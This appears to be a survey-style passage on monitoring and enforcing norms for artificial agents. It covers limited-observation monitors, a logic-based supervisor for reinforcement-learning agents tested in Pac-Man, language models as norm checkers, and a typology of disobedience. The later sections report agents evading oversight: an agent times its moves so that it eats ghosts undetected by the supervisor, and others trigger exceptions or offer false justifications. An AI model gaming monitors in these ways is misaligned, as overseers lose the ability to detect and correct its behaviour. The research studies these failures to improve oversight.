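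When a monitor cannot see enough to check a norm, a designer can approximate the norm with one that the monitor can check. Suppose a parcel is due by step 3, but the monitor can look at the customer's doorstep only after steps 2 and 4. If the parcel is missing at the first look and there at the second, it may have arrived on time at step 3 or late at step 4. The closest norms that the monitor can check are "deliver by step 2" and "deliver by step 4".

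The stricter version catches every late delivery but also punishes sellers who deliver at step 3. The looser one punishes no honest seller, but any seller who knows when the monitor checks can treat step 4 as the real deadline. Since mistaken sanctions weaken deterrence, the looser version is often better for imposing fines, while the stricter one suits cases where a missed violation would be dangerous. The marketplace could also announce "deliver by step 2" as the actual rule, which would prevent undeserved fines but give every seller one step less to deliver.

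Agents can also monitor each other. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) describes a scheme by Alechina and others in which agents do this alongside their own tasks and receive tokens that cover the cost of monitoring. The scheme can achieve perfect monitoring in equilibrium, or a designer can reduce monitoring and accept a small probability of violations.

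### A supervisor for agents that learn

A monitor that reports violations does not prevent further ones, so Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, checks for compliance just before the agent acts. Reinforcement-learning agents learn from rewards how valuable each action is in each state, and normally take the most valuable one. Before the agent chooses, Neufeld's normative supervisor removes the actions that would violate a norm.

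The supervisor represents norms in defeasible deontic logic, where a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. A designer can therefore add a permission such as "the orange ghost may be eaten" without rewriting the general ban. In every state, the supervisor translates the agent's observations and the relevant norms into a set of facts and rules. A theorem prover then derives which actions are forbidden, in time proportional to the size of that set. If every action violates a norm, the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil", an action that violates the fewest norms.

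Neufeld tested this on the game Pac-Man, where the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and eating them earns extra points. The norm forbids eating ghosts. The supervisor also needs "counts as" rules to apply the norm. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost might move into the same square.

In 1,000 supervised games in the full-size maze, an agent trained to hunt ghosts ate only 43 and still won 90.7% of the games. Each violation occurred when the agent was trapped with no lawful move. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, but choosing a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds.

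The small maze exposed a weakness:

| Method | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| no norm | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| supervisor during play | 46.6% | 0 |
| penalties during training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

With the supervisor alone, the agent won fewer games because it had planned without knowing about the norm and had to improvise when the supervisor blocked its preferred move. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that follows a one-way street to a private road. By the time the supervisor intervenes, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally.

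To solve this problem, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) introduced the method used in the last two rows. During training, the supervisor penalises the agent for each violation. The agent learns to minimise expected violations first and to maximise its score second, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. This lets the agent take the norm into account when planning, but it may still commit avoidable violations, which a supervisor can block during play.

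Penalties of equal size do not work for contrary-to-duty obligations. In another game, a merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked, must negotiate by giving up its goods. It cannot get far from home without passing through one dangerous area. The supervised merchant gave up its goods there and took a safe route around the next one. The merchant trained with penalties fought instead, because fighting and negotiating both counted as violations and carried the same penalty. An earlier attempt to express the rules in temporal logic had done worse. One of its two versions never let the merchant leave the area around its home, and the other let it walk through both dangerous areas.

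Choosing the lesser evil by counting violations also has a weakness, because the count depends on how the norms are written. Neufeld added a second rule against eating blue ghosts to protect them more than orange ones, so eating a blue ghost broke two rules. The supervised agent then ate about 2 blue and 34 orange ghosts in 1,000 games. Duplicating a rule is convenient when it is deliberate, but a legal code that happens to repeat a minor rule in three places would give that rule three times the weight.

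### Language models as checkers and translators

Someone has to write all these rules in logic by hand. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) evaluates models on norms in scenes presented as text or images. It presents language models as an alternative to hand-written rules because they can work with norms in ordinary language and take the social situation into account.

The simplest method is to ask a model for a verdict. In their simulated markets, Ye and Steinhardt gave a model the list of norms and one agent's recent actions, and told it to answer 1 for a clear violation and 0 for none. They used its answers as the "ground truth" about who had broken a norm, so any mistakes in them would also affect the measured accuracy of the agents' reports. Such a judge would struggle to apply the delivery rule if the order was not among the recent actions it was given. It also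 cannot answer that the evidence is inconclusive.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the error rates of such judges on 200 invented cases under a Japanese privacy law. The law forbids companies from using personal data beyond the stated purpose without consent, except in cases such as emergencies. They compared a single model with a team in which one agent interpreted the law, one assessed the business context, one assessed the risks, and a coordinator decided. Both used GPT-3.5-turbo.

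| Cases | Single model correct | Team correct |
|---|---|---|
| clear violations (50) | 100% | 100% |
| clear compliance (50) | 16% | 90% |
| consent or ambiguous (100) | 44% | 49% |
| all (200) | 51% | 72% |

The third row follows from the others. The single model caught every clear violation, but it also classified 84% of the clearly lawful cases as violations. The team avoided most of these false positives, but it did no better than chance on the harder cases, and it took almost seven times as long.

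The test used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old at the time, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. But a checker's rate of false alarms matters even when it is fairly low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are violations, and a checker catches all of them but also flags 10% of the lawful plans. It reports 145 violations, of which 95 are false.

A model can instead translate the norms once and leave the verdicts to a program. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares how well models translate legal texts into the logic that Neufeld's supervisor uses. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into the programming language Prolog. The model first identifies who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule allows it. It then describes the scene in ordinary language, including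 facts the rule leaves unstated, for example that a line marking forbids crossing into the oncoming lane to overtake. Finally, it expresses the result as logical predicates and writes the Prolog code.

Describing the scene gives the program the background knowledge that legal texts rely on, but if the model supplies a wrong fact, the program will apply it in every case. A lawyer can still find the mistake by reading the rules and correct it once. Mistakes are harder to find when a model judges each case afresh, because they need not follow any rule.

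### Why an agent broke the rule

A correct report of a violation still leaves open how to respond. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentional violation and distinguish four types:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| direct violation | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | impose the sanction and review the monitoring |
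| justified exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help | record the violation but waive the sanction |
| civil disobedience | activists openly post banned images that show breast self-examination | impose the sanction and record the protest for a review of the rule |
| trolling | a car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | impose the sanction, ignore the case when reforming the rule, and review the sanctions |

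Their procedure has three stages. A monitor establishes which norms applied and whether the agent broke one. A classifier then assigns the violation a type, which determines the response. The classifier checks first for a valid justification, and then for a valid excuse, which makes the violation unintentional. A violation counts as civil disobedience if the agent declares it publicly, gives a valid explanation, protests explicitly and is willing to accept the sanction. It counts as trolling if the agent declares it publicly, states no reason and shows signs of wanting the sanction, such as boasting. Any other violation counts as a direct violation.

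Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them, so waiving the taxi's fine leaves the speed limit unchanged and the violation on record. They also use the four types to argue against regimenting every rule once an activity moves online. If a platform made it technically impossible to post the banned images, it would lose the signal that its rule might need to change.

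Agents can use the same distinctions when they decide whether to obey. For each pair of options, an agent adds up the reasons for choosing one and the reasons against choosing the other. In the activists' case, the reasons for open protest over obedience add up to 8 and the reasons against protest to 3, so protest is acceptable. The reasons against obedience add up to 5 and those for it to 4, so protest is also required. Slavkovik and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations, and one more point in favour of obedience would have made protest optional.

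Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the procedure on a running system, and they assume that the institution makes no mistakes. The procedure relies heavily on what agents say about themselves. An agent gains little by falsely claiming to protest, since it still gets the sanction, but a false justification can remove the sanction. At the minimum level, the institution checks only that a justification is relevant, fits the agent's account and does not contradict reliable evidence. If nobody can see inside the taxi, "my passenger was ill" passes this test every time. The institution would have to demand evidence, such as a hospital record, before granting the waiver. Because a protest must be declared publicly, an agent that protests anonymously counts as an ordinary violator. Slavkovik and colleagues leave out whistleblowing, where anonymity can be essential.

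### Errors in the translation

A monitor's verdict can be wrong even if its program works correctly. Van Binsbergen and colleagues leave two steps to people: interpretation, which turns a legal text into formal rules, and qualification, which establishes the facts of a case in the terms of those rules. The parties may dispute either step in court.

The delivery monitor is based on a mistaken interpretation of the rule. If a seller realises at step 1 that it has no stock and refunds immediately, the monitor moves to D2, keeps counting, and then requires a second refund by step 5. We could send the monitor to Repaired after any early refund, but sellers could then cancel a sale as soon as they got a better offer. The sentence "deliver within three steps, otherwise refund" does not make clear whether the marketplace wants to accept an early refund in place of delivery.

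Translations can also forbid too much. One of Neufeld's temporal formulas represented cutting down a tree as "being at a tree now and at wood in the next step". A merchant already carrying wood was not allowed to cut down a tree, but the formula would also have stopped it from walking from a tree to wood already lying on the ground.

Human judges face the same problem, since they also interpret rules and establish facts. But people can test a formal rule on difficult cases before it takes effect. For the marketplace, an early refund and a late delivery would be good tests. Neufeld's supervisor also stores a report of each violation it detects, so an investigator can reconstruct the situation and see which rules led to the verdict. Neither method helps with a case that nobody thought to test and the supervisor did not detect.

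### Keeping the letter of a norm

An accurate translation can still allow behaviour that defeats the norm's purpose. Suppose a seller takes orders for goods it never had, keeps each payment for four steps and then refunds it. The seller gets a series of interest-free loans, but the monitor reports each order as Repaired and never reports Violated. The marketplace could stop this with a further norm, such as one that allows at most one order in twenty to end in Repaired.

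Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this kind of behaviour norm avoidance. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed outside for walks. Learning agents can behave similarly. In one version of Pac-Man, the player may not eat ghosts except in self-defence, when an orange ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts in order to trigger the exception.

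Alcaraz's test looks at how the exception came about. An agent is responsible for it if another available action would have made it less likely that the norm would cease to apply. Using an exception is acceptable if something outside the agent's control caused it and the agent could not have reached its goal while complying. It is also acceptable if the agent caused it while pursuing a legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise. (As printed, the definition requires both excuses at once, which contradicts Alcaraz's explanation and would condemn people who adopted a dog simply because they wanted one.)

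Alcaraz thinks norm avoidance is easier to prevent in artificial agents than in people, because people can lie about their intentions and have a right, for example, to adopt a dog for whatever reason they like. This is plausible for an agent with explicit goals and a known model of its environment, but less convincing for language-model agents, whose stated reasons may not determine what they do.

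Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure would not catch any of these agents, because it classifies behaviour as obedient if no norm was broken. Neufeld found a similar problem in an experiment where the supervisor removed forbidden moves during both training and play. The agent won 80.5% of its games in the small maze and the supervisor reported no violations, yet the agent ate 138 ghosts in 1,000 games. It had learned to reach the power pellet at the same time as the ghost. The game then made the ghost edible and let the agent eat it in a single step, but the supervisor had checked the move while the ghost was still inedible. Neufeld noticed only because the experiment also counted the ghosts eaten. When another rule kept the agent away from the power pellet, it ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of its games.
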